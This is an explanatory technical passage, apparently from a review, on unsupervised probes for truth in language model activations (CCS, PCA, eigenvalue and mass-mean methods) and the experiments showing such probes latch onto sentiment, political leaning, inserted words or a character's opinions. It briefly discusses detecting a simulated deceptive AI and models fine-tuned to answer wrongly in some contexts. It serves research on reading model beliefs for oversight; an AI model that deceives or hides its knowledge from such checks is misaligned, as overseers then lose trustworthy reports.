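Schouten and Bloem argue that CCS should aim for relative consistency, meaning that X + Y should be small compared with X and Y themselves. The effect of this change can be seen by comparing three made-up directions, using their projections for the same two pairs. The losses assume a θ of length 1 and use the corrected confidence loss.

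| Direction | Pair 1 (X, Y) | Pair 2 (X, Y) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Var(X − Y) | 2E[XY] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 4 | −2 |
| B | 0.1, −0.1 | −0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| C | 3, 1 | −3, −1 | 0.47 | 0.002 | 4 | 6 |

Direction A behaves as a truth direction should. Direction B has the same pattern at a tenth of the size and could easily be noise. Along C, both texts of a pair always fall on the same side of zero. This direction might track the topic of the question, if topic affected x⁺ three times as strongly as x⁻.

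The consistency loss rates A and B equally, and the confidence loss alone would choose C. PCA cannot separate A from C, because the differences are 2 and −2 for both. Adding the two losses, as CCS does, gives A the lowest total. The cross term 2E[XY] also picks A, and Schouten and Bloem build their replacement for CCS on it. They take the variance of X + Y and subtract the variances of X and Y:

(E[X²] + E[Y²] + 2E[XY]) − E[X²] − E[Y²] = 2E[XY]

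The more negative the result, the more the two projections cancel when added.

Finding the best direction then requires no training. For any θ, 2E[XY] equals θᵀMθ, where the matrix M is the average of φ̃(x⁺)φ̃(x⁻)ᵀ + φ̃(x⁻)φ̃(x⁺)ᵀ over all pairs. An eigenvector of M is a nonzero vector that M simply multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. The eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue gives the lowest 2E[XY] of any direction of length 1. It can be computed directly with standard linear algebra, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. The sign ambiguity remains, since θ and −θ give the same value.

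A subtler preference for size remains, since A beats B by −2 to −0.02 only because its projections are ten times larger. Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing the variance of X + Y by the summed variances of X and Y, which gives 0 for A, 0 for B and 1.6 for C. This ratio ignores size, so it cannot separate A from B. In their experiments, the two versions scored within two points of each other except at the answer token on SNLI, where subtraction reached 82% and division 73%.

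The eigenvalue method matched CCS's accuracy almost exactly when CCS gave nearly the same accuracy from every starting point, and fell between CCS's best and worst runs when its accuracy varied widely. On SNLI at the answer token, for instance, CCS ranged from 49% to 90%. Schouten and Bloem had hoped to find separate directions for classifying activations and for altering them, but both formulations led to the same eigenvectors.

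### Other ways to weight the terms

Two earlier projects had already taken the objective apart. Fry and colleagues proposed a "midpoint-displacement" loss, which rewards a large gap between the two projections and penalises a midpoint far from zero. For θ of length 1 it is

L = (λ − 1) E[(X − Y)²] + λ E[(X + Y)²]

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying out the squares gives

L = (2λ − 1)(E[X²] + E[Y²]) + 2E[XY]

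At λ = 0, this objective is the negative variance of the differences, so minimising it amounts to PCA. At λ = ½, the size terms vanish and only the cross term of the eigenvalue method remains. Above ½, the objective penalises directions with large projections.

Fry and colleagues searched for the λ that gave directions most like those of CCS, and it was always 0.9 or higher. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS, compared with 0.78 between separate CCS runs. PCA's accuracy was similar to that of CCS, but its directions were rather different, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.17.

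Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term in CCS favours high-variance directions, but CCS also penalises variation that the two texts in a pair share. PCA on pair differences has no separate penalty for this shared variation.

No single λ gave the best accuracy on every dataset. When Fry and colleagues used labels to choose λ, the best value was often close to 0 on one dataset and close to 1 on another. PCA and CCS had similar average accuracy, but each was far more accurate than the other in some cases. On news topics in DeBERTa, PCA reached 82.5% and CCS 50%, while on Amazon reviews in UnifiedQA's decoder, CCS reached 94% and PCA 77%.

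VINC-S, EleutherAI's successor to CCS, gives confidence and consistency separate weights. It adds a term that rewards similar scores for paraphrases and an optional term that uses labels. It also finds its direction as an eigenvector. The tests used models fine-tuned to make systematic errors in some contexts. EleutherAI fitted the probes in contexts where the models answered truthfully, then tested the probes on harder questions in contexts where the models did not.

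Averaged over layers, EleutherAI's best settings included the variance term and left out the consistency term. Their AUROC was 0.648, compared with 0.611 when the two terms had equal weight, as in PCA. Schouten and Bloem's subtraction method keeps only the consistency part of the identity, and it also works well. But the tests differ. Schouten and Bloem measured accuracy on new questions from the same dataset, while EleutherAI measured transfer to a context where the model gives wrong answers. EleutherAI also describes all of its effects as small, so its result is weak evidence against consistency.

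### Where PCA loses the truth direction

PCA nearly matched CCS in 2022 because the set-up was favourable. In most of those experiments the text ended with the answer, so the activation came from the one token that differed between x⁺ and x⁻. Schouten and Bloem used that position but also tried the full stop after it, which is the same token in both texts. At the full stop, PCA's accuracy fell nearly to chance on three datasets. The table gives accuracy at the full stop in per cent, and the CCS figures are medians of 30 runs.

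| Dataset | CCS | PCA | Eigenvalue method | Best lower component of PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 (fourth) |
| Cities | 98 | 51 | 99 | 97 (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 93 | 92 (second) |

At the answer token, PCA had scored between 94% and 100% on the same three datasets. The last column shows that the pair differences still contained information about truth at the full stop, but other features varied more. Schouten and Bloem suspect that PCA found a direction with high overall variance, much like C in the example. CCS and the eigenvalue method avoided it because its variation was mostly shared by both texts.

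This limits the conclusion that the contrast pairs account for nearly all of the accuracy. That holds when truth is the largest difference between the two texts, but when it isn't, the consistency requirement can add 40 points. Even at the full stop, PCA reached 99% on Spanish-to-English translations and 87% on film reviews, so token position alone doesn't predict whether it will work. Someone with labels could search the lower components for the right one, but without labels there is no obvious reason to prefer the fourth component to the first.

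### When the strongest contrast is something else

A better objective can reject a shared feature such as C because the feature is inconsistent, but a feature that takes opposite values in the two texts is harder to exclude. Schouten and Bloem found an example in COPA, a dataset in which the task is to choose the more plausible of two possible causes or effects of a given sentence. CCS had a median accuracy of 55% at the answer token, and the top direction from the eigenvalue method reached 53%.

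To see what that direction tracked, they read the items with the most extreme projections. In one, a host serves dinner to his guests. The choice in which the guests went hungry projected to 3.2, and the one in which they were gracious projected to −2.3. In another, a man cuts in front of the narrator in a long line. Confronting him projected to 2.3, and smiling at him projected to −2.9. The unpleasant choice projected higher in both items, although it was implausible in the first and plausible in the second. Both choices projected near zero in an item with little difference in tone, about whether pressing the gas pedal made a car accelerate or its door open.

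The top direction therefore seems to represent sentiment. Many COPA items pair a pleasant event with an unpleasant one, so sentiment can satisfy consistency and confidence about as well as truth can. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run at 68%. The model appears to represent which choice is plausible, but CCS usually misses it because another contrast is stronger.

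Schouten and Bloem based the sentiment interpretation on inspecting examples by eye and had no separate sentiment labels to test it against. They also needed the correct answers to see that the second direction was the useful one.

The eigenvalues can help identify, without labels, datasets where CCS may be unreliable. For Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue was much larger than the others, which suggests that the pairs differed in one main way. For COPA, two eigenvalues stood out, and for SNLI the values were more evenly spread. CCS was least reliable on the datasets with flatter distributions, which helps explain why different starting points gave different results there. However, a single dominant eigenvalue indicates only that there is one strong contrast, which may not be truth.

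In 2026, Canavan and colleagues found the same problem with Llama 3.1 8B on LIAR, a collection of political statements. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the CCS and PCA probes matched the leaning labels more closely than the correctness labels. A probe fitted with labels on number comparisons did the same, so the problem also affects methods that use labels.

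They hoped that some lower principal component would track truth, so they tried combining the scores from the first 128 or 256 components. One version set the weights by agreement among the components, and another by how well each component ranked true number comparisons above false ones. On LIAR, only these combinations did not follow political leaning more than factual correctness. But on a set of online comments, when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the combined probes still tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely.

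## Does consistency under negation single out knowledge?

Sentiment and political leaning can satisfy the CCS loss, although Burns and colleagues designed it to find what a model takes to be true. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a model represents a statement as true, it represents the negation as false, so some direction in its activations gives the two opposite scores.
2. Few other features behave this way.
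3. A probe with a low CCS loss therefore reads the model's knowledge.

Even if few features are consistent under negation, something still has to separate truth from the others. The argument also assumes that training will find one of these features rather than some other pattern with a low loss.

The least disputed point is that truth itself is consistent under negation. CCS could hardly have reached its 2022 accuracies unless some direction close to correctness gave opposite scores to the two statements in a pair. But a model might never determine whether a given sentence is true. Burns raised this worry about future models and compared them to MuZero, a game-playing program whose superhuman knowledge of its games is not connected to language.

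A model might also be unsure, and Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that CCS discards degrees of belief. Suppose a model is 60% confident in a statement and 40% confident in its negation. A probe that output those probabilities would have a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would lower the total loss to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards them regardless of the model's confidence. A linear probe can produce them just by increasing the length of θ. A loss that rewarded accurate probabilities would need truth labels. At best, then, a CCS probe can identify which of the two statements the model is more confident in.

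### Burns's case for a short list

In December 2022, Burns defended the claim about "few" features in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. He thought features other than truth would pass too. A model trained on human text should also represent what a person would say is true, and Burns guessed that the models of the time might represent only that. He also wrote that the 2022 experiments did not show that CCS could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say.

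He proposed finding all the candidates and then choosing among them. He expected the list to be short because most points of view are not useful for a model to represent. On a typical question, it might be useful to represent whether an answer is true and whether people would think so, but representing whether Bill Gates would think so is useful only if the prompt mentions him. A modified CCS could look for the candidates one at a time, requiring each new direction to have a low loss and be uncorrelated with those already found.

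Choosing one of eight candidates takes three bits of information, or the answers to three yes-or-no questions. Burns expected to need between one and three bits, and thought that even ten, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, might not be very different. He also hoped to get these bits without labels, by using questions that no person can answer. On those questions, the "what a human would say" feature should give scores near 50%, while the beliefs of a more capable model should give confident ones.

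A model might also represent what a deceptive AI would say. Burns suggested that a model simulating such an AI would have to track when the AI was lying. If so, the lies should be easier to predict from the simulation's representations than from the honest ones, and this difference would distinguish the two.

Burns presented the plan as a rough sketch, without experiments. The test with unanswerable questions works only when people realize they don't know the answer. On a popular misconception, the human feature would give as confident an answer as the model's own. The plan also depends heavily on the number of candidates, because a longer list takes more bits to choose from and makes it more likely that two candidates agree on every question anyone can check.

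### Any yes-or-no property can fit the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss on its own excludes almost nothing. Take any yes-or-no property of questions, and let h be 1 for a question that has the property and 0 for one that doesn't. Their first theorem states that some probe has a loss of zero and gives h as its answer to every question. The probe is

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

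Putting these scores into the CCS formulas gives

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, since either h or 1 − h is 0

answer = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

For instance, let h record whether a question contains the word "Japan". For "Is Paris in Japan?" and "Is Tokyo in Japan?", the probe gives the "Yes" text a score of 1 and the "No" text a score of 0. For "Is Paris in France?", it does the reverse. Its scores are perfectly consistent and confident, but they don't depend on where either city is. (A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach zero loss.) There are 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to answer 600 yes-or-no training questions, and each has a probe that is just as consistent and confident.

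The loss can't single out truth even if real probes never reach zero loss. The second theorem, which uses the corrected confidence loss, shows that for any probe and any set of yes-or-no answers, there is another probe with exactly the same loss that gives those answers. The new probe keeps the original scores wherever the original answer is already the desired one, and replaces each score p with 1 − p everywhere else. For example, a pair's scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The answer changes from 0.85 to 0.15, but the loss is 0.02 in both cases. This is the sign ambiguity of CCS again, except that the sign can now change from one question to the next.

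Neither theorem shows that a linear probe could compute these scores or that training would find such a probe, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Restricting the search to linear probes is of limited help, because a linear probe can overfit a few hundred pairs to any set of answers. But a direction found that way will fail on new questions unless the model encodes the property in some general way. So the claim that few features pass the test is false if it refers only to the loss, but it could still be true of the features that models encode linearly and that training tends to find.

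Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar objection from probability theory. For any proposition A, the probabilities of A and not-A sum to 1. If A is "x is true and commonly believed", then not-A is "x is false or not commonly believed", and their probabilities sum to 1 just as those of x and its negation do. They add that checking every axiom of probability would exclude some properties but still leave many besides truth.

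The property "true and commonly believed" is not always consistent under negation. If a claim is true but few people believe it, neither the claim nor its negation has the property, so a probe that applies the same test to both texts gives each a score of 0, and the consistency loss is 1. The property therefore fits the loss only if the probe applies a different test to the negated text, or if the data contain no such claims, as is the case for most datasets of simple facts. "Most people believe this" is a more worrying alternative, because it gives opposite scores whenever most people believe one of the two texts.

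The probe in Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem also has to distinguish the two texts, because it outputs h for one and 1 − h for the other. Subtracting each group's mean should make that difficult.

### Low loss at chance accuracy

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30b. They paired statements about science and companies with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Like Burns and colleagues, they normalised the statements and the negations separately. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50% under the usual convention, which chooses the sign of the probe that gives the higher accuracy.

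| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average score, plain statements | Average score, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |

At layers 56 and 60, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation, even though only about half of the plain statements were true. At layer 52, they learned some other pattern that was also unrelated to truth. A probe that ignored the activations could get a loss of 0.20, so all of these probes look excellent when judged by their loss. Earlier experiments had found accurate probes with a high loss, while these probes were inaccurate despite a low loss.

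The table comes from nonlinear probes with a hidden layer of 100 units. Subtracting the means gives both groups the same average projection along any direction, which leaves a linear probe little with which to separate them. A probe with a hidden layer can still use other differences, such as how the two groups spread out. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes from a variety of methods and settings, but they give detailed figures only for this kind of probe. Their result is therefore strong evidence that a low loss doesn't guarantee accuracy, but weaker evidence about why linear CCS fails.

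Even an accurate probe might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who relies on an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. The forecaster gets good predictions by reversing every tip, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions or invest by them. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they propose that a pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it to perform its task, and it can sometimes be wrong. A low CCS loss doesn't establish any of these. Levinstein and Herrmann still think that language models may have beliefs, since keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text.

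### "Banana" and "Shed"

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice. Their main model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022, and they took activations from layer 30 of 80. They also used T5-11B, which was in the original CCS experiments, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with PCA on pair differences and with k-means, which sorts those differences into two clusters. They fitted each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, not just the one with the lowest loss.

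In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review followed by "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Both prompts in a pair got the same word, so one might end in "positive. Banana" and the other in "negative. Banana".

All three methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy on Chinchilla to 50%. PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews instead, and many of the CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy. Other CCS runs, which differed only in their starting point, did not.

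The effect varied with the model and task. Chinchilla showed roughly the same pattern on yes-or-no questions about a passage. On encyclopedia topics, PCA and k-means still did well at finding the right answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. T5-11B resembled Chinchilla on reviews and passages. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, but some of its CCS runs also found the word.

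### Why a shared word can mislead the probe

When Farquhar and colleagues presented these results on the Alignment Forum, a reader pointed out that they seemed impossible. A probe that detects "Banana" gives both texts in a pair the same score. If both scores are 1, the consistency loss is 1. PCA shouldn't find the word either, because anything the two texts share should cancel when one text's activations are subtracted from the other's.

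The answer is that the probe detects whether the label matches the word, counting "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed" as matches.

| End of the text | Score for "Banana" | Score for a match |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

The two match scores in each pair are opposite, so the loss is zero. Combining them in the usual way gives 1 for every "Banana" review and 0 for every "Shed" review. The classifier therefore separates the two words, even though the probe itself doesn't simply detect "Banana".

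Subtracting the group means doesn't prevent this. It removes the label, because every text in a group has the same label. But in both the "positive" and "negative" groups, half of the texts match and half don't, so subtracting the average of ½ leaves scores of ½ and −½, which are still opposite within each pair.

A match of this kind is an exclusive-or (XOR), which depends on whether two yes-or-no features agree. A linear probe can't compute it from the two features alone. Suppose the probe adds w for "Banana" and v for "positive" to a constant b. The two matching texts score w + v + b and b, and the two non-matching texts score w + b and v + b. Both pairs add up to w + v + 2b, so the matching texts can't both score above a threshold while the others both score below it. A linear probe can find the match only if the model has already computed it and encoded it along another direction.

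It is surprising that a model would do this for an arbitrary word like "Banana". Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, suggested that models which linearly represent two features tend to represent their XOR linearly too, even when the XOR has no obvious use. Samuel Marks, who had worked on mass-mean probing with Tegmark, thought the claim was "absolutely bonkers" and ran experiments to refute it. He reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that Shah was right.

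A model with N basic features has about 2ᴺ possible XORs, so it can't set aside capacity for all of them. A commenter on Marks's post suggested that the XORs are a side effect of packing many computations into the same layers. The way the model represents one feature may then depend slightly on whether another is present, and a probe can pick up that dependence.

In these experiments, truth is also an XOR with the label, as the discussion of Marks's post notes, because a text is correct when its label matches the tone of the review. A stricter normalisation that removed every such XOR would remove truth along with "Banana". This structure also means that each clear yes-or-no property shared by both texts in a pair can add another candidate to Burns's list.

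### Alice's opinions

Real data rarely contain anything as artificial as "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues next added a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, they inserted a statement that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The text ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is", followed by a label.

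On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and did badly on the review's actual sentiment. One mention of her view was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL usually took several mentions, so Farquhar and colleagues used five sentences emphasizing her opinion to get a clear effect.

The probes may have found what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues give another reading in a footnote that fits the results equally well. Each text contains the word "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the label, and the probe might just detect whether the two words are the same. This is the "Banana" explanation again, but with a match that is more natural for a model to compute. The prompt also states that everyone copies Alice, which makes the matching label the more likely continuation, so the direction could also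 track which label is more likely. On all three readings, a feature other than the correct answer satisfies the loss, but only the reading about Alice's beliefs would show that CCS confuses a model's knowledge with a character's beliefs.

Another experiment avoided the repeated word by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options. In the worked examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company. The prompt explained that she deliberately answered those wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Half of the new texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues set each probe's sign using only the other half, to see whether its answers reversed on companies.

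Nearly half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on companies while staying accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means continued to give the right answer on both. The T5 models provide little evidence of the same effect, since T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with or without Alice's politics and the probes on T5-11B had mostly learned whether a text was about a company. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiment on three other models and could not reproduce the effect.

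It is also unclear which statements count as true in this experiment, because the final line of the prompt reports what Alice says, for example that she says "Choice 1". When the text is about a company, the prompt implies that Alice answers wrongly, so the accurate final line is the one that gives her wrong answer. A probe whose output matched Alice's answers could therefore have detected whether the final line was accurate rather than the topic of the text.

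### The wording of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also tried prompt changes that a researcher might make without trying to distract the probe. They gave Chinchilla questions from TruthfulQA, each with a possible answer, and asked whether that answer was true. In one version, they added instructions to interpret each question literally and to avoid common myths. In another, they wrote that a Professor Smith had been given the same instructions.

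Accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with either set of instructions, especially for PCA and k-means. Mentioning the professor mattered little, since the instructions alone also helped. On T5-11B, most results were close to chance with every wording. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on such details, and that researchers have no principled way to choose a prompt. Choosing the most accurate prompt requires labels.

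The difference might have arisen because the instructions led the model to work out the answers more carefully, or because they made existing information about truth more salient. Results from Laurito and colleagues favour the second explanation for Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. They used the same three wordings on CommonClaim, a set of statements that includes many misconceptions. PCA rose from 66% with the plain prompt to 79% with either set of instructions, and CCS rose from 66% to 73% and 76%. Logistic regression, which uses labels, stayed at 81% throughout, so the information was about equally available each time, but the methods without labels were worse at picking it out with the plain prompt.

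Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS's and PCA's answers to individual questions. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, they should agree on 68% of questions. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the consistency requirement has little effect, since PCA wasn't designed around it.

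The agreement is weak evidence on its own, because any two reasonable methods will tend to fail on the same questions if some questions are harder for the model. The consistency requirement also made a large difference in some of Schouten and Bloem's later tests, where CCS avoided shared features that PCA picked up, but it can't reject the match with "Banana".

### Removing shared features by clustering

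The XOR explanation suggests subtracting the group means separately within the "Banana" reviews. The probe picks up "Banana" instead of truth because the match between word and label varies across the dataset. Among the "Banana" reviews alone, every "positive" text is a match and no "negative" text is, so the subtraction would remove the match completely. It would not remove truth, because some of those reviews are positive and others are negative.

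Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalisation, which builds on this idea. They first average the two activations in each pair. The label and truth take opposite values in the two texts, so both should cancel, leaving mostly what the texts share. A clustering algorithm then sorts these averages into groups without being told what the groups are or how many to expect. Within each cluster, they normalise the activations for texts with the first answer separately from those for texts with the second, then fit CCS or PCA as usual.

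They used this procedure only for fitting and tested with ordinary normalisation, because they wanted a direction that would also work on data outside the original clusters. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on Mistral-7B.

| Task | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Reviews with random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
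| Reviews with Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | CCS | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | PCA | 66 | 66 | 81 |

The improvement with random words is large, and Laurito and colleagues found similar gains across six models. This improvement supports the explanation that a shared word enters through its match with the label, although logistic regression remained at least 13 points ahead. With Alice's opinion, CCS improved by 21 points but PCA hardly changed. Laurito and colleagues also found her opinion less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral-7B, only a few of the CCS probes seemed to follow it.

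Cluster normalisation did not help with the plain prompt on CommonClaim, which had no added distraction to remove. Laurito and colleagues say the method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character. It also requires the averages to contain no information about truth, which they think holds in practice but needs further study.

Clustering would probably also miss features that differ between the two texts, because they would cancel in the average just as truth does. One example is the sentiment that seems to have misled CCS on COPA. Another is what most people believe, which usually takes opposite values for a statement and its negation.

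### How many candidates are left?

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns's expectation of a short list. Internet text comes from people with many different views, so representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict it. Each of these sets of beliefs could be as consistent under negation as the model's own. More consistency rules wouldn't necessarily help, because a well-simulated character's beliefs would satisfy them too. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to cope with distractions like "Banana", but not with simulated beliefs.

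The evidence for this is weaker than for "Banana". A repeated word could more simply explain the result with Alice's stated opinion, and the experiment with her unstated opinion worked on only one model. In the forum discussion, Farquhar and colleagues described another attempt, using claims that imply a political stance. They had hoped to show that CCS can find other people's beliefs, but the probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. Most of them still thought their hypothesis was at least 90% likely to be correct. Canavan and colleagues later found that probes on LIAR followed political leaning more than factual correctness. This is closer to what Farquhar's group was looking for, but a probe can detect a statement's leaning without representing what anyone believes.

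A weaker version of Burns's plan could survive the "Banana" result. A direction that depends on two particular words will be useless on texts without them, so testing each candidate on several datasets should eliminate many such matches. A direction that tracks what educated people believe would be much harder to eliminate, because those beliefs agree with the truth on almost every question researchers can reliably answer. None of the experiments shows how to choose between that direction and one that tracks truth without using labels. Burns has since contributed to a different approach, described by Wen, Ankner and colleagues in *Unsupervised Elicitation*. It trains models without human labels and was competitive with training on such labels for TruthfulQA and for checking mathematical answers.

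### Consistency as a test for other features

For some purposes it doesn't matter that CCS can find features other than truth. Schouten and Bloem point out that every yes-or-no feature should be consistent in this way, since the probabilities of yes and no sum to 1. They treat CCS as a general test of whether a model represents a chosen feature. The researcher writes pairs of texts that differ in that feature and, ideally, in nothing else. The method needs no labels for individual texts and doesn't assume that the model would agree with human labels. Farquhar and colleagues also allow that contrast pairs may be a useful tool for studying models.

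The quality of the pairs is therefore decisive, because in a case like COPA the researcher still has to find out which difference the probe picked up.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) used CCS in this broader way on 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested whether activations distinguish harmful statements, such as insulting stereotypes, from safe ones. They attached "Yes" and "No" to both kinds of statement, and also checked whether agreeing with a safe statement scored about the same as rejecting its harmful counterpart.

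Some of the pairs that Sadiekh and colleagues used differed only in the word "not", so a probe could have passed by detecting it. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in the models that had separated harmful from safe statements well, which suggests that the probes on those models had relied on the meaning of the negation. Researchers can run such a control only after they think of the alternative explanation, which was easy for "not" but would have been harder for the pleasant and unpleasant endings in COPA.

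## Mass-mean probing: the difference between two averages

Sentiment, political leaning and the word "Banana" could all mislead CCS because it had no truth labels to rule them out. Mass-mean probing needs such labels, but it doesn't need contrast pairs and it has no sign ambiguity. Marks and Tegmark average the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺ and those of the false statements to get μ⁻. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

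θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A statement with activation x then gets the score

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

The data are centred first, which puts the cut-off at the overall average. When half of the statements are true, the cut-off is halfway between μ⁺ and μ⁻. If 80% were true, it would be four times as close to μ⁺ as to μ⁻, and many true statements could fall below it.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026) recount in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that Kenneth Li and colleagues moved activations along this difference to make a model's answers more truthful, shortly before Marks and Tegmark turned the same direction into a classifier.

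### Why logistic regression tilts

Marks and Tegmark proposed the method because logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when nothing else in the data correlates with truth. For example, suppose an activation has two entries. Truth adds y × t to it, where y is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and t = (1, 0) is the truth direction. An unrelated feature, such as whether the statement is about Europe, adds z × f, where z is 1 if it is and −1 if it isn't, and f = (1, 1) is that feature's direction. The activation then has four possible values.

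| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about Europe | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| True, about elsewhere | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| False, about Europe | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| False, about elsewhere | (−2, −1) | −4 | −1 |

The average true activation is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so their difference is θ = (2, 0), which lies exactly along t. The other feature cancels because it is equally common among true and false statements.

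Logistic regression finds a different direction. When a direction separates the training data perfectly, an optimiser can keep lowering the loss by making θ longer. As θ grows, it turns towards the widest-margin separator, the direction that leaves the largest gap between the nearest true and false points. Here that direction is (1, −1), which is at right angles to f, so z has no effect on the score.

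The table also shows that the mass-mean direction cannot separate the true statement at (0, −1) from the false one at (0, 1), because it gives both a score of 0. The tilted direction, (1, −1), classifies all four statements correctly, but it isn't the direction along which truth changes the activation. Moving along it would make a statement "truer" and also less European.

Marks and Tegmark expect this kind of overlap to be typical. If a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, as many researchers suspect, the features cannot all be at right angles to one another.

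Logistic regression predicts the label from the activation, whereas the difference of means predicts the activation from the label. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) formalizes this distinction for concept directions in neural networks. Its method finds the vector that best predicts the activations from the labels in the least-squares sense. With two classes, that vector is the difference between the class means.

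Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder may give weight to a source with no relevant signal in order to cancel noise that it shares with other sources. The usual remedy is to multiply the decoder's weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. In the example, the covariance matrix for all four points has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying the tilted direction (1, −1) by this matrix gives the truth direction (1, 0).

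A difference of means also tends to change less than a trained probe's weights when the training data change. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports fitting directions five times, each time leaving out a different part of the data, and comparing the two least similar versions. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the median cosine similarity was 0.99 for the difference of means in both models, and 0.82 and 0.84, respectively, for the probe's weights. Those directions concerned whether a model would solve a task rather than whether a statement was true, and stability doesn't show that a direction is the right one.

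### Correcting for covariance

When the test statements come from the same source as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark correct for the overlap between features:

p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each class's own mean, so it describes variation unrelated to the label. In the example, subtracting (1, 0) from the true points leaves (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and subtracting (−1, 0) from the false points leaves the same pair. Every entry of Σ is therefore 1, and Σ has no inverse because these centered points do not vary along (1, −1).

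Adding a small number to each variance solves this. With 0.1 added, Σ has rows (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and Σ⁻¹θ is proportional to (1.1, −1). The four statements in the table now score 1.2, 1, −1 and −1.2, so the corrected probe separates them all.

Adding e gives a direction proportional to (1 + e, −1), so the choice of e determines where the direction falls between the widest-margin separator (e near 0) and the plain difference of means (large e). Real datasets require a similar choice. Marks and Tegmark's Spanish vocabulary dataset has 354 statements, while an activation in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 entries, so there is no variation within the classes along most directions.

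The corrected probe is the same as linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. That method looks for the direction w along which the class means are far apart relative to the spread within each class, by maximising

(w · θ)² / (wᵀΣw)

In the example, the ratio is 4 / 1.1, or about 3.6, for w = (1, 0) and about 21 for w = (1.1, −1). The means are closer together along the tilted direction (about 1.5 apart, compared with 2), but the ratio is higher because the points within each class hardly vary along it.

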